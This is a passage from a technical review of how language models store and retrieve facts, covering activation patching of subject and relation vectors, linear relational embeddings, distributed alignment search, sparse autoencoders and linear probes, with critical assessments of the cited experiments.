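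The state at "Japan" can't contain anything about currencies in "Given Japan, its currency is", but it can in "The currency of Japan is". If the unrelated relation interfered with the subject vector, accuracy should be clearly lower in the second word order. It was only about two points lower on average (94.6% against 96.5%), so a subject vector computed in a question about currency works almost as well in a question about capitals. Relation vectors can contain information about the subject only when the relation follows it, and their accuracy was a point higher in that order.

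Exchanging both vectors adds little difficulty. If the subject and relation exchanges failed independently, their joint accuracy for country–capital facts in the first word order would be 97.1% × 93.6% = 90.9%, and the observed accuracy was 91.1%. Observed accuracy was above the corresponding product in 10 of the 12 cases.

Wang and Xu take the joint result as evidence that the model combines two separate components. But both vectors come from the same reference prompt, so a trace of the answer in either would help the model produce "yen". A stricter test would take the subject vector from "The language of Japan is" and the relation vector from "The currency of Brazil is". The expected answer would still be "yen", but it would not be the answer to any of the three prompts.

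### Exchanges that have to succeed

The nearly perfect object accuracy follows from the architecture, just as restoring the final token's top-layer state always restores the clean probability. Overwriting layers 15 to 31 at the final token has the same result as overwriting layer 31 alone, so any transformer would repeat the reference prompt's answer. The few failures in the table probably come from averaging the vectors.

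Exchanges in late layers work even when the reference prompt is unrelated. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, exchanged last-token states in four newer models, using unrelated reference prompts as a control. In late layers, states from these prompts overwrote the answer in 92% to 97% of cases at the peak. An object exchange at layer 31 is therefore not evidence of how the model represents facts.

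A similar problem affects subjects and relations in the lowest layers. When a subject is a single token, overwriting its state from layer 0 upwards is almost the same as typing a different word. High accuracy is therefore expected in "Given France, its capital is", because the states taken from "Japan" would be identical whichever relation followed. When the relation comes before the subject, the exchange does test whether it matters that the model processed "Japan" after "currency".

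Wang and Xu also exchanged vectors one layer at a time, which shows how deep an exchange still works and is more informative than testing only whether it works. They plotted the expected answer's probability after each exchange beside its probability after changing the text. Subject and relation exchanges had clear effects in early to middle layers, and object exchanges in middle to late layers. At their best, all three came close to the effect of changing the text.

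Agarwal's experiments produced the same reversal. Replacing the state at "France" with the state at "Japan" changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers, but only 2% to 4% in late ones. For last-token exchanges, the rate rose from about 2% to between 88% and 97% in late layers. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the switch came at about layer 20, later than the boundary near layer 15 that Wang and Xu found in Llama-2 and Mistral. However, Agarwal's pairs shared the same relation, so the subject exchange could have succeeded by transferring an answer the model had already computed. Wang and Xu's pairs are less open to this problem.

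### Moving a relation at the last token

Wang and colleagues proposed that the last token's hidden states carry the relation but not the subject in an intermediate range of layers, before the token holds an answer. They tested this by transplanting those states from a reference prompt into a source prompt. In one test, the reference prompt was "Given milk, the color of this food is" and the source prompt was "Given blueberry, the taste of this food is". The model should answer "blue" if only the relation moves, and "white" if the subject moves too.

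They transplanted all the last-token states from layer 1 up to an end layer, then raised the end layer step by step. Since no other position reads these states, this is equivalent to exchanging only the state at the end layer. The table shows how often the model gave the intended object and how often the reference prompt's own.

| End layer | Country–capital: intended | Country–capital: reference's own | Ten relations: intended | Ten relations: reference's own |
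|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 7.5% | 0% | 2.1–8.3% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 88.3% | 3.5% | 82.3–91.3% | 2.9–8.5% |
| 18–32 | 3.3% | 94.1% | 2.4–6.3% | 87.3–97.5% |

This is stronger evidence than the object exchange because, at layers 9 to 17, the answer combines the relation from one prompt with the subject from the other, and neither prompt would produce it alone. The separation isn't perfect, since the model gave the reference prompt's own object in up to 8.5% of cases, although Wang and colleagues conclude that no subject information leaks at this stage.

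Agarwal found the same pattern with prompts such as "The official language of Japan is" as the reference and "The capital of France is" as the source. The answer "French" would mean that only the relation moved, and "Japanese" would mean that the model copied the reference prompt's answer. The table gives each model's results at its best layer for moving the relation alone. The last column gives the layer from which exchanges between prompts with the same relation reliably changed the answer.

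| Model | Best layer | Only the relation moved | Answer copied | Different subject takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 of 28 | 81.8% | 3.8% | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 of 32 | 78.8% | 0% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 of 36 | 81.1% | 0% | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 20 of 32 | 86.4% | 11.4% | 24 |

These prompts covered word forms and chemical symbols as well as facts. Random vectors rarely produced either kind of answer, so disturbing the state does not generally cause the effect.

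Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, had already found something similar when the answer is in the prompt. In one of their tasks, each prompt has a story and a question asking for a detail, such as the name of the city or the main character. They moved the last-token state from a prompt that asks about the city into a prompt with another story and another question. In Pythia-2.8B, this had no effect before layer 13. At layers 15 and 16, the model gave the second story's city as accurately as it normally answers such questions. After layer 27, it mostly gave the first story's city, which Variengien and Winsor compare to hard-coding an answer.

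The experiments covered 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including factual recall. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the expected answer kept at least 70% of its normal probability. The exchange also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state doesn't merely record word order. In Pythia-2.8B, the later components behaved much as they did on an ordinary prompt containing the second story and the first question. This partly addresses the worry that an exchange forces the model into an artificial computation, at least for this task.

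### Asking for a fact without stating the relation

Wang and colleagues tested whether an extracted relation could work without a competing relation in the prompt. They gave the model only "Given France," or "France-", inserted a relation vector from the intermediate layers at the last token, and checked whether the model continued with the right object. For most relations, accuracy was not much lower than with the full prompt, and for some it was higher. Accuracy dropped more for difficult relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation.

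They also extracted each relation vector from prompts about different subjects. This changed the accuracy only slightly, as expected if the vector contains little information about the subject of its source prompt. The experiment lacks a comparison with the same short prompt and no inserted vector. "Given France," alone probably would not often lead to a capital, but some subjects may suggest one attribute so strongly that the model produces it without the vector.

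A last-token state can also contain information about the form of the request rather than the relation. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Pythia-410M on made-up capitals in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." The model could complete these sentences but never gave the capital after "- Capital of X:". Replacing the layer-4 state at the final colon with one from a sentence about the same fact raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A state from a different capital fact raised it to 95.1%. A state from a question about currency raised it to 94.6%, and the model still answered with capitals.

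So a transplanted state can help by making the model answer at all. This could account for part of the success with the prompt "Given France,", which doesn't ask for anything. It can't account for all of the success, because the model has to give a capital, a language or a currency depending on the inserted vector. The vector must therefore contain the relation, but it probably contains more. In Wang and Xu's test, both prompts have the same form, so this problem doesn't arise.

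Wang and colleagues also used relation vectors to make a model answer a different question. For "What is the currency of Germany?", inserting the vector for the capital relation should make the model answer "Berlin". This worked in 71.5% to 91.8% of cases, depending on the relation. Adding a sentence such as "Actually, I am asking the capital city" worked in only 1.8% to 15.8%. These low figures are surprising for models tuned to follow instructions, so the comparison may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues scored the answers.

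Variengien and Winsor applied the same idea to texts with misleading instructions. They took a last-token state from one prompt that a person had checked and inserted it into other prompts asking the same question. Distracting text reduced Pythia-12B's accuracy to 15.5%, and the exchange raised it to 97.5%. The method does not need correct answers for the other prompts, but it relies on every prompt asking the same question.

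### What moves along with a whole vector

Exchanging all 4,096 numbers of a hidden state transfers everything the state encodes. Huang and Wu's team tested how specific such an exchange is in Llama-2-7B, one of the models that Wang and Xu studied. In the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", they replaced the state at the last token of "Paris" with the state from "Tokyo is a large city". If the state contains the continent, the answer should become "Asia". They then made the same exchange in "People in Paris speak", where an edit that affects only the continent should leave the answer "French" unchanged.

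The score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same. A vector that always transferred every attribute would score 50%. The whole vector scored 40.5% on names held out from training, so some exchanges must have produced neither the old answer nor the new one. The best method, which exchanged a trained subspace of the state, scored 60.1%.

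Exchanging a subject vector should change every attribute, since the subject itself has changed. But interchange accuracy can hide an incomplete effect, because it records only which answer ranks first. Chen and colleagues instead measured how much of the effect of actually changing the wording carries over between prompts. One of their questions was who developed the software SLIB. Changing the name to JDeveloper should shift the model towards "Oracle Corporation" and away from "Java", JDeveloper's programming language. They recorded how the name change affected hidden states in questions about the programming language, then added those changes to the developer question's hidden states halfway through the network. They compared the resulting shift with the one produced by changing the name in the developer question itself.

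Compared with predicting no shift, this reduced the error in plain text by 45% for the smaller Qwen model and 49% for the smaller Llama. For the smaller Gemma, it reduced the error by only 22%, but by 58% or more when the input began with Gemma's usual opening marker. Replacing states, as Wang and Xu do, gave nearly the same errors as adding changes.

Chen and colleagues then asked how much of the shift depends on the question. Let $\delta_1$ be the shift towards "Oracle Corporation" over "Java" in the developer question, and $\delta_2$ the shift towards "Java" over "Oracle Corporation" in the language question. They define

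$$s = \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2}, \qquad h = \frac{\delta_1 - \delta_2}{2}$$

so that $s$ measures movement towards each question's own answer and $h$ measures movement towards the same answer in both. For instance, if $\delta_1 = 3$ and $\delta_2 = -1$, then $s = 1$ and $h = 2$. Most of the effect is a general preference for "Oracle Corporation", which helps one question and harms the other.

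With plain text, the transfer in the small models mainly reproduced $h$. It reduced the error in $s$ by 8.7% in Qwen-0.5B and increased it by 11.4% in Llama-1B, but in Qwen-7B it reduced the error by 50.2%. A researcher who tested only one question per subject could mistake the general preference for recall.

These results are compatible with Wang and Xu's high accuracies. Wang and Xu kept only facts that their models answered correctly, while Chen and colleagues chose facts without checking this, and the candidate answers often had tiny probabilities. Wang and Xu's models were also larger than the small ones here. But the results show that an exchange can move a model towards words associated with the new subject without fully reproducing the effect of naming that subject.

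### Do high scores predict successful exchanges?

Wang and Xu argue that their scores identify the right vectors, because exchanges work in the layers where average scores are high. They compare the two sets of curves only by eye. Both sets also start high at a one-token subject for architectural reasons, so some agreement is inevitable. They don't report whether states with higher scores have larger exchange effects.

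Causal tracing can point to a layer where edits work well on average without predicting which facts are easier to edit there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly. Causal tracing had motivated the choice of layer 6 for edits to this model's weights, and edits there worked very well. But facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer were not easier to edit, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13).

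Hase and colleagues then tried to predict the success of edits across several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%, which shows why the comparison has to be made within a layer. There may have been little for tracing to explain, since average success was above 96% in every layer except the last. Changing weights also differs from exchanging a state, so the result doesn't show that knowledge-encoding scores are uninformative.

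A suitable test for Wang and Xu's scores would work as follows:

1. For each reference prompt $i$, compute the SES of every hidden state at layer $l$ and position $j$. Call it $S_{i,l,j}$.
2. Insert that state into a source prompt about another subject and relation. Measure the change in the logit of the expected answer minus the logit of the original answer, and call this $E_{i,l,j}$.
3. Fit the equation below on half of the facts, then check on the other half whether including the score improves the predictions.

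$$E_{i,l,j} = \alpha_{l,j} + \beta\,S_{i,l,j} + \varepsilon_{i,l,j}$$

The term $\alpha_{l,j}$ is the average exchange effect at that layer and position, and $\varepsilon_{i,l,j}$ is the remaining error. If $\beta$ is clearly positive and the predictions improve, the score contains information about individual states beyond their layer and position. The most useful layers would be those around the boundary, where some exchanges succeed and others fail. In the lowest layers, nearly all subject exchanges succeed, which leaves little to predict.

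The test should include states with low scores. If exchanging them also changes the answer, the cut-off of 0.05 misses states that affect it. For 168 prompts with six tokens each, scoring and exchanging every state once would take about 64,500 patched runs, fewer than computing all three knowledge-encoding scores for the same prompts would take.

### Patching a fact stated in the prompt

Wang and Xu use their findings to improve a simple form of knowledge editing, in which the prompt states a new fact before asking about it. A model given the statement "The capital of France is Berlin" often still answers "Paris". They suggest that the model's late-layer state at "is" already contains "Paris", which conflicts with "Berlin". To remove the conflict, they overwrite this state with a mean vector taken from "Berlin" in layers 0 to 14 while the model processes the statement.

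The test used 3,000 altered facts. The efficacy score is the share of cases in which the new object becomes more probable than the original.

| Form of the new statement | Text only | With patching |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Berlin." | 0.171 | 0.664 |
| "Given France, its capital is Berlin." | 0.143 | 0.657 |
| Question and answer | 0.192 | 0.685 |

The improvement is large, but about a third of the edits still fail. The improvement is also weak evidence for the object vectors in Wang and Xu's map, because those are at the final token of a prompt in layers 15 to 31, whereas the inserted vector comes from an ordinary word in the early layers. Removing "Paris" from the state might be enough to produce the improvement, whatever replaces it. Inserting the vector for an unrelated city would test this.

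Wang and Xu also report an efficacy magnitude, which they define as the average probability of the new object minus that of the original. At least one of the reported magnitudes can't fit this definition. For the question-and-answer form without patching, the magnitude is 0.231 and the efficacy score is 0.192. The difference in probability is at most 1 in the 19.2% of cases that succeed and at most 0 in the rest, so its average can't exceed 0.192.

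Wang and Xu acknowledge that the editing method needs to be more accurate, and suggest that rewriting a representation doesn't capture all of the original knowledge. They have not yet tested their account on longer generated text or general question answering, where a model may need several facts and the answer may not be the next word.

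## Extracting directions from whole hidden states

When Wang and Xu replace the state at "France" with the state at "Japan", they change 4,096 numbers at once, but perhaps only a few combinations of them matter for the capital. Researchers look for those combinations as a single direction or a subspace. Some methods only average hidden states, while others train on labels or on the results of replacing states.

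### Means and differences of means

The simplest summary of a group of hidden states is their average, or mean vector. The mean of the states at the names of European cities contains something about Europe, but also everything else these states share, such as the fact that they stand for cities. To remove the shared part, researchers subtract the mean of a comparison group:

$$v = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert}$$

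This needs two labelled groups and no training. However, the groups must match in every respect except the one of interest.

The states in this example are invented and have only two coordinates. The first is higher for European cities than for Asian ones, and the second is higher for capitals.

| City | State |
|---|---|
| Paris | (7, 4) |
| Rome | (5, 4) |
| Lyon | (5, 1) |
| Tokyo | (3, 4) |
| Osaka | (3, 1) |
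| Mumbai | (1, 1) |

Suppose a researcher compares Paris and Rome with Osaka and Mumbai. The means are (6, 4) and (2, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the direction of either mean alone reveals little about the continent. Their difference is (4, 3), with length 5, which gives $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. Along this direction, Paris has the coordinate 8 and Osaka has 3. Giving Paris the coordinate of Osaka produces

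$$(7, 4) + (3 - 8)(0.8, 0.6) = (3, 1)$$

which is the state for Osaka. The edit has changed the continent, but it has also turned a capital into an ordinary city, because both European examples were capitals and neither Asian one was. If the researcher compares Paris and Lyon with Tokyo and Mumbai instead, the means are (6, 2.5) and (2, 2.5), and the direction is (1, 0). The same edit now gives (3, 4), an Asian city that is still a capital.

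For the capital relation, a researcher could compare the hidden states for "The capital of X is" with those for "The currency of X is", using the same countries in both groups. With three groups, the differences between the mean hidden states span a plane. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), for instance, fits a two-dimensional space for continents from the mean states for Africa, Asia and Europe.

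*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction that separates right from wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions, and found that the choice of comparison group had a large effect. The paper computed the direction from 50 questions by subtracting the mean hidden state of a comparison group from the mean for right answers. When the comparison group was questions with no answer attached, the direction picked the right answer in Gemma-2-2B only 27.6% of the time; that direction mainly registered that some answer was present. When the comparison group was wrong answers, the figure was 66.5%. A classifier trained on the same 50 questions came within 2.1 percentage points of the mean difference, so training gained little at this sample size.

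### Approximating the step from subject to object

A difference of means gives one direction for one contrast, but it doesn't describe how a model gets from France to Paris and from Japan to Tokyo. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) approximated this mapping with a matrix and an offset, which they call a linear relational embedding.

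Let $s$ be the state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $o$ the top-layer state from which the model predicts the object. For a fixed relation, the layers in between compute some complicated function $o = F(s)$. Its Jacobian $J_i$ at subject $i$ is the matrix of derivatives, which gives the change in each number of $o$ per small change in each number of $s$. Averaging over $n$ facts gives

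$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big], \qquad o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The constant $\beta$ scales up the averaged derivatives because they understate how much $o$ changes between subjects, by a factor of about four for capitals. Hernandez and colleagues set it to 2.25 for GPT-J.

They could estimate $W$, which has almost 17 million entries in GPT-J, from only eight facts per relation because they computed the entries from the model's own derivatives. Learning the matrix from eight examples by linear regression did worse, as did adding the mean of $o_i - s_i$ to every subject's state.

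They tested 47 relations in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the approximation and the full model predict the same first token. Causality is the share of cases in which an edit derived from the approximation makes a chosen other object the model's top prediction. The edit inverts the matrix to find how the subject's state must change:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

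Here $o'$ is the top-layer state for a subject that has the desired object. $W^\dagger$ is a pseudo-inverse that keeps only the matrix's strongest directions, because a full inverse would amplify noise in the weak ones. The table shows some results for GPT-J, with ranges over different wordings of the prompt.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 0.92–0.93 | 0.96–0.97 |
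| Capital of a country | 0.84–0.87 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.78–0.81 | 0.90 |
| Person's occupation | 0.41–0.46 | 0.55–0.58 |

Faithfulness averaged 59% across all relations and exceeded 60% for almost half of them, while causality averaged 81%. An edit only has to push the state far enough in a useful direction, which may be easier than predicting the answer. The researchers also chose the layer and the rank of the pseudo-inverse to maximise causality, which somewhat inflates that figure. The capital results come from only 16 test countries at a time.

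For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J produced the correct name for 69 companies. The relations with the worst results tended to have people or companies as their objects.

The approximation also depends on the layer. For the sport relation, it worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model erases information about the subject at that point to make room for predicting the next word. The drop would also occur if the information stayed in place, because once the last token has copied the relevant information, changes to the subject's state no longer affect the output and the derivatives shrink towards zero. The drop disappeared when the prompt ended at the subject, which fits this second explanation well, because the subject's own state then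 leads directly to the prediction.

### Which relations are linear, and why

Newer models show a similar spread. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) report faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers in OLMo-3-7B. They could predict much of this variation with a measurement that doesn't involve the relation.

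They placed each subject in the neutral prompt "X is known for" and applied an averaged Jacobian from other subjects of the same type. This produced a ranked list of words, and they checked how high it placed the model's answer to the actual question, such as the capital. The higher the answers ranked for a relation, the more faithful its linear embedding tended to be, with a correlation of 0.74 over 28 relations. Across seven models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74.

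A matrix therefore seems to work best when the subject's state already makes the answer prominent. If so, the good results for capitals support Geva and colleagues' account, in which the state at "France" contains "Paris" before the model applies the relation. The evidence is only correlational, though, and some relations don't fit the pattern. A name's gender is easier to predict than the ranking suggests because there are only two possible answers, while fathers are harder because there are hundreds.

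Scoring only the first token also inflates some results. When the model was asked which university a person attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that ignored the person and always gave this word would be 59% faithful.

Rohweder and colleagues then tested what the offset and the matrix term each contribute to an embedding, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which the model answered correctly. The embedding for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. Combining its offset with the matrix term for largest cities also gave 12 correct capitals, while the offset alone gave none. So the offset appears to specify the relation and the matrix term to specify the subject, at least for two relations this similar. The offset may matter less for word forms, since *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025)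 found that the matrix alone worked nearly as well for them.

Twelve out of 22 is about 55%, far below 87.5%. The two experiments used different settings, but the embedding may also depend partly on the capital being the country's most prominent city.

### From a matrix to concept directions

A linear relational embedding is a map, and editing a fact often calls for a single direction. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, obtained directions by running the map backwards. For a concept such as "located in France", they took the states $o$ for the object "France", mapped them back into the space of subject states, averaged the results and scaled the average to unit length:

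$$\tilde v_o = \mathbb{E}\big[W^\dagger(o - b)\big], \qquad v_o = \frac{\tilde v_o}{\lVert \tilde v_o \rVert}$$

The state at "Paris" should have a higher coordinate along the "located in France" direction than along those for other countries. The edit meant to make the model place Paris in Germany subtracted the "located in France" direction from the state at the last subject token in every layer and added the "located in Germany" direction.

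They took $o$ from layer 21 of Llama-2-7B instead of the top layer and averaged it over all the object's tokens. The comparison covers new subjects across several types of relation. Here causality only requires the new object to become more probable than the old one, which is easier than making it the top prediction.

| Method (Llama-2-7B) | Classification accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted embedding | 0.81 | 0.78 |
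| Inverted embedding, top layer and first token only | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Linear classifier (support vector machine) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Mean vector | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Using an earlier object layer and all the tokens improved classification but not causality. Mean vectors may have low causality because they point in nearly the same direction. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99, like the means in the example above, differ by a vector of length 0.14, so subtracting one and adding the other barely changes the hidden state. If the real means were similarly close, the edits were weak unless the researchers scaled them up.

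Chanin and colleagues had to exclude the relation between countries and their capitals. Only France has Paris as its capital, so there is no other country on which to test a "capital is Paris" direction. The method suits relations in which many subjects share an object, such as companies with headquarters in the same city.

### Training a subspace on exchanges

All the methods so far find a direction first and test it by editing afterwards. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the edits themselves as training data. Let $h$ be a state from the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", and $\hat h$ the state at "Tokyo" in another prompt. Let $R$ be a matrix with $k$ rows, which are directions at right angles to one another. Exchanging only the coordinates along these directions gives

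$$h' = h + R^\top(R\hat h - Rh)$$

With $k = 1$, this is the edit of a single coordinate, and with $k = 4{,}096$ it is the exchange of the whole state. Training adjusts $R$ so that the expected answer $y$, here "Asia", becomes as probable as possible after the exchange:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid h \leftarrow h')$$

The method needs many pairs of prompts with known expected answers. It also needs a separate training run for each candidate hidden state, and *HyperDAS* (2025) notes that this means searching over all layers and tokens. A six-token prompt in a 32-layer model would require up to 192 runs. Knowledge-encoding scores could shorten this search considerably.

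The loss rewards any subspace that produces "Asia", including one that also changes the language or the time zone. When Huang and colleagues swapped a trained continent subspace in their *RAVEL* experiments, the time zone also changed in 62% of cases. They therefore added a second term to the loss that rewards leaving other attributes unchanged, and called the result multi-task DAS. Even then, the model may not normally use the subspace, a problem known as the subspace illusion.

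### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels for its training. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the state from this list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_1(h - b_2) + b_1\big), \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2 + \lVert f \rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises using many features. Each column of $W_2$ is a direction in the space of hidden states and ideally represents one recognisable concept.

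For the comparison in Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type. They still needed labels to identify the features that concern continents, so they trained a classifier to predict the continent from as few features as possible. Another drawback is that editing through an autoencoder changes more than the chosen features, because an imperfect reconstruction replaces the original state.

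### How the methods compare

The *RAVEL* data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The city data alone include 3,552 names, 150 prompt templates and six attributes. The table extends the comparison of whole-vector exchange with the best method, using the same score in percent. The first column of results is for names that were not in the training data, and the second is for new prompt templates.

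| Method | What it learns from | New names | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | Hidden states; labels to choose components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states; labels to choose features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe subspace, whose removal hides the attribute from a classifier | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
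| Selected coordinates of the state | Exchanges | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Exchanges | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Exchanges, including other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The ranking follows the amount of relevant supervision quite closely. This is partly because the score measures how well exchanges succeed, and the bottom three methods are trained on exchanges. But these methods were also tested on names or prompts that were not in their training data, so their advantage isn't just memorisation.

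*MIB* supports this ranking, with DAS again performing best and autoencoder features doing no better than the state's individual coordinates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark. The best description of an attribute may therefore not be a linear subspace.

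An attribute is rarely encoded in a single direction. Multi-task DAS did well with subspaces of about 4% of the hidden state's dimensions, or roughly 160 directions. Larger subspaces changed the target attribute more often but also disturbed other attributes more.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods. Exchanging a city's country tended to change its language, and exchanging its latitude changed its longitude, though the researchers could separate language from continent. The benchmark counts a changed language as an error, but if Paris were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese, so a perfect score would require the model to store facts as more independent than they are.

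The subspace for a city's country became more specific with depth. Between layers 8 and 16, the share of other attributes that the exchange left unchanged rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The overall score was highest at layer 16, near the end of Wang and Xu's range of subject vectors in the same model. The layers with the highest subject scores are therefore not necessarily the best for isolating an attribute.

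### Probes that read the relation

Linear probes look for information without editing anything. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, used them to find out which parts of the attention output reveal the relation. They recorded the model just before it produced the object. At this position $t$, attention head $h$ in a given layer contributes

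$$\Delta_h(t) = W_{O,h}\sum_j A_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)$$

where $V_h(j)$ is the information the head can copy from position $j$, $A_h(t,j)$ is the attention it pays to that position, and $W_{O,h}$ maps the result into the space of hidden states. Adding up all the heads gives the layer's full attention output. Keeping only one term of the sum gives the part that comes from a single token, such as the last token of the subject.

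Each test had five relations with five training examples each. The researchers selected up to 3,000 numbers per relation that best distinguished it from the others, then trained a linear classifier on them by minimising cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct relation. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
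|---|---|
| Full attention output | 86.79% |
| Contributions of separate heads | 91.09% |
| Contributions from the subject's last token, heads added together | 59.85% |
| Contributions from the subject's last token, separate heads | 64.59% |

Keeping the heads separate helps, perhaps because signals from different heads can cancel when the model adds them. It also gives the selection step many more numbers to choose from, but that can't fully explain the improvement, since the last row has just as many and does far worse. Most of the readable information about the relation evidently reaches the recall position from tokens other than the subject's last one. This agrees with the exchange experiments, in which the relation and the subject arrive at the last token separately.

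The prompts contained the whole sentence with the names blanked out, for example one stating that somebody is the mother of somebody else. The probe only had to detect the wording that expresses the relation, so it does not show that the model has recalled a fact.

The task became much harder with 16 relations. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged 72.13% and ranged from 39.76% for "part of" to 99.24% for a star's constellation. Precision was lower for relations with many possible objects and for those whose subject and object are often linked by other relations.

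To trace a prediction, Popovič and Färber multiplied each input number by its weight in favour of the predicted relation over the alternatives, then added up the products for each head. These sums show exactly how the probe reached its decision but, as the researchers stress, not how the model reached its answer.

### What hidden states add to the output

Probes would be valuable even without a causal role if hidden states held much knowledge that the output doesn't reveal. In one example, Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then left a third repetition for the model to complete. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time, while a linear relational embedding applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject gave the true answer 54% of the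 time. But the prompts were designed to provoke a false answer, so the model's output was a poor guide to its knowledge.

Without such provocation, the advantage depends heavily on the comparison. Armstrong and colleagues' correctness direction beat the usual method, choosing the answer with the highest log-probability, by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gain was 38 to 52 points, but only with a direction computed from TruthfulQA itself. A direction computed from science questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, so neither direction seems to measure correctness in general. Log-probability is also only one way to use the model's output, so a large gain over it doesn't show that hidden states would beat a stronger baseline.

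Three other studies of 2026 compared hidden states with richer baselines and found small gains or none:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to an error detector based on the output. It measured the gain in AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random error above a random correct answer. On one task, the gains were 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama, where the output-based detector was already nearly perfect. On multiple-choice questions they were 0.0289 and 0.0596.
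- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a hidden-state probe predicted whether an answer was correct 2.4 percentage points better than the best features of the prompt, which was within the noise.
- When models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026).

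The last of these did find hidden knowledge in a task where the wording of an answer gave no clue to whether it was correct. The model had to judge where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for hidden states when the task is to estimate numbers. Linear models trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the model's text output did, especially for less common statistics.

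Most of these results concern whether an answer is correct, which may be unusually hard to read from hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that correctness depends on whether the output matches the world, which a model need not represent, whereas a model must somehow encode any decision it makes itself. The subject and the relation are more like such a decision, because the model cannot produce "Paris" without using both. Small gains for correctness are therefore no reason to doubt that directions for the subject and the relation exist.

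## Testing a direction by deleting or reversing it

Researchers can test a candidate direction by editing a hidden state's coordinate along it. If the model relies on the direction, removing the coordinate should weaken the answer, and replacing it with the value from another prompt should push the model towards that prompt's answer. Wei, Fang and colleagues tried both in *From Parameters to Answers*, using questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" They wanted to separate the request, which concerns Kenya, from the fact the model retrieves, which is Africa. In the main experiment, they used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, and edited only the state at the last token of the prompt.

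### Building the request direction

The state for a question about Kenya differs from the state for a question about China partly because the answers differ. Wei and colleagues therefore removed what they could identify as the answer, and kept the rest:

1. They fitted the continent plane from the previous section to the mean states for Africa, Asia and Europe, using two countries for each continent. Let $P$ be the projection onto it.
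2. They gave the model two records, such as "Kenya has marker dax" and "China has marker fep", and asked for the first or the second. The mean difference between the two requests, without its part in the continent plane, gives a selection direction $\eta$. It concerns choosing between items in the prompt, not recalling a fact.
3. For each pair of countries, they subtracted one state from the other, removed the continent plane and the selection direction, and scaled the remainder to unit length:

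$$\tilde d = (I-P)(h_{\text{Kenya}} - h_{\text{China}}), \qquad r = \frac{\tilde d - (\eta\cdot\tilde d)\,\eta}{\lVert \tilde d - (\eta\cdot\tilde d)\,\eta \rVert}$$

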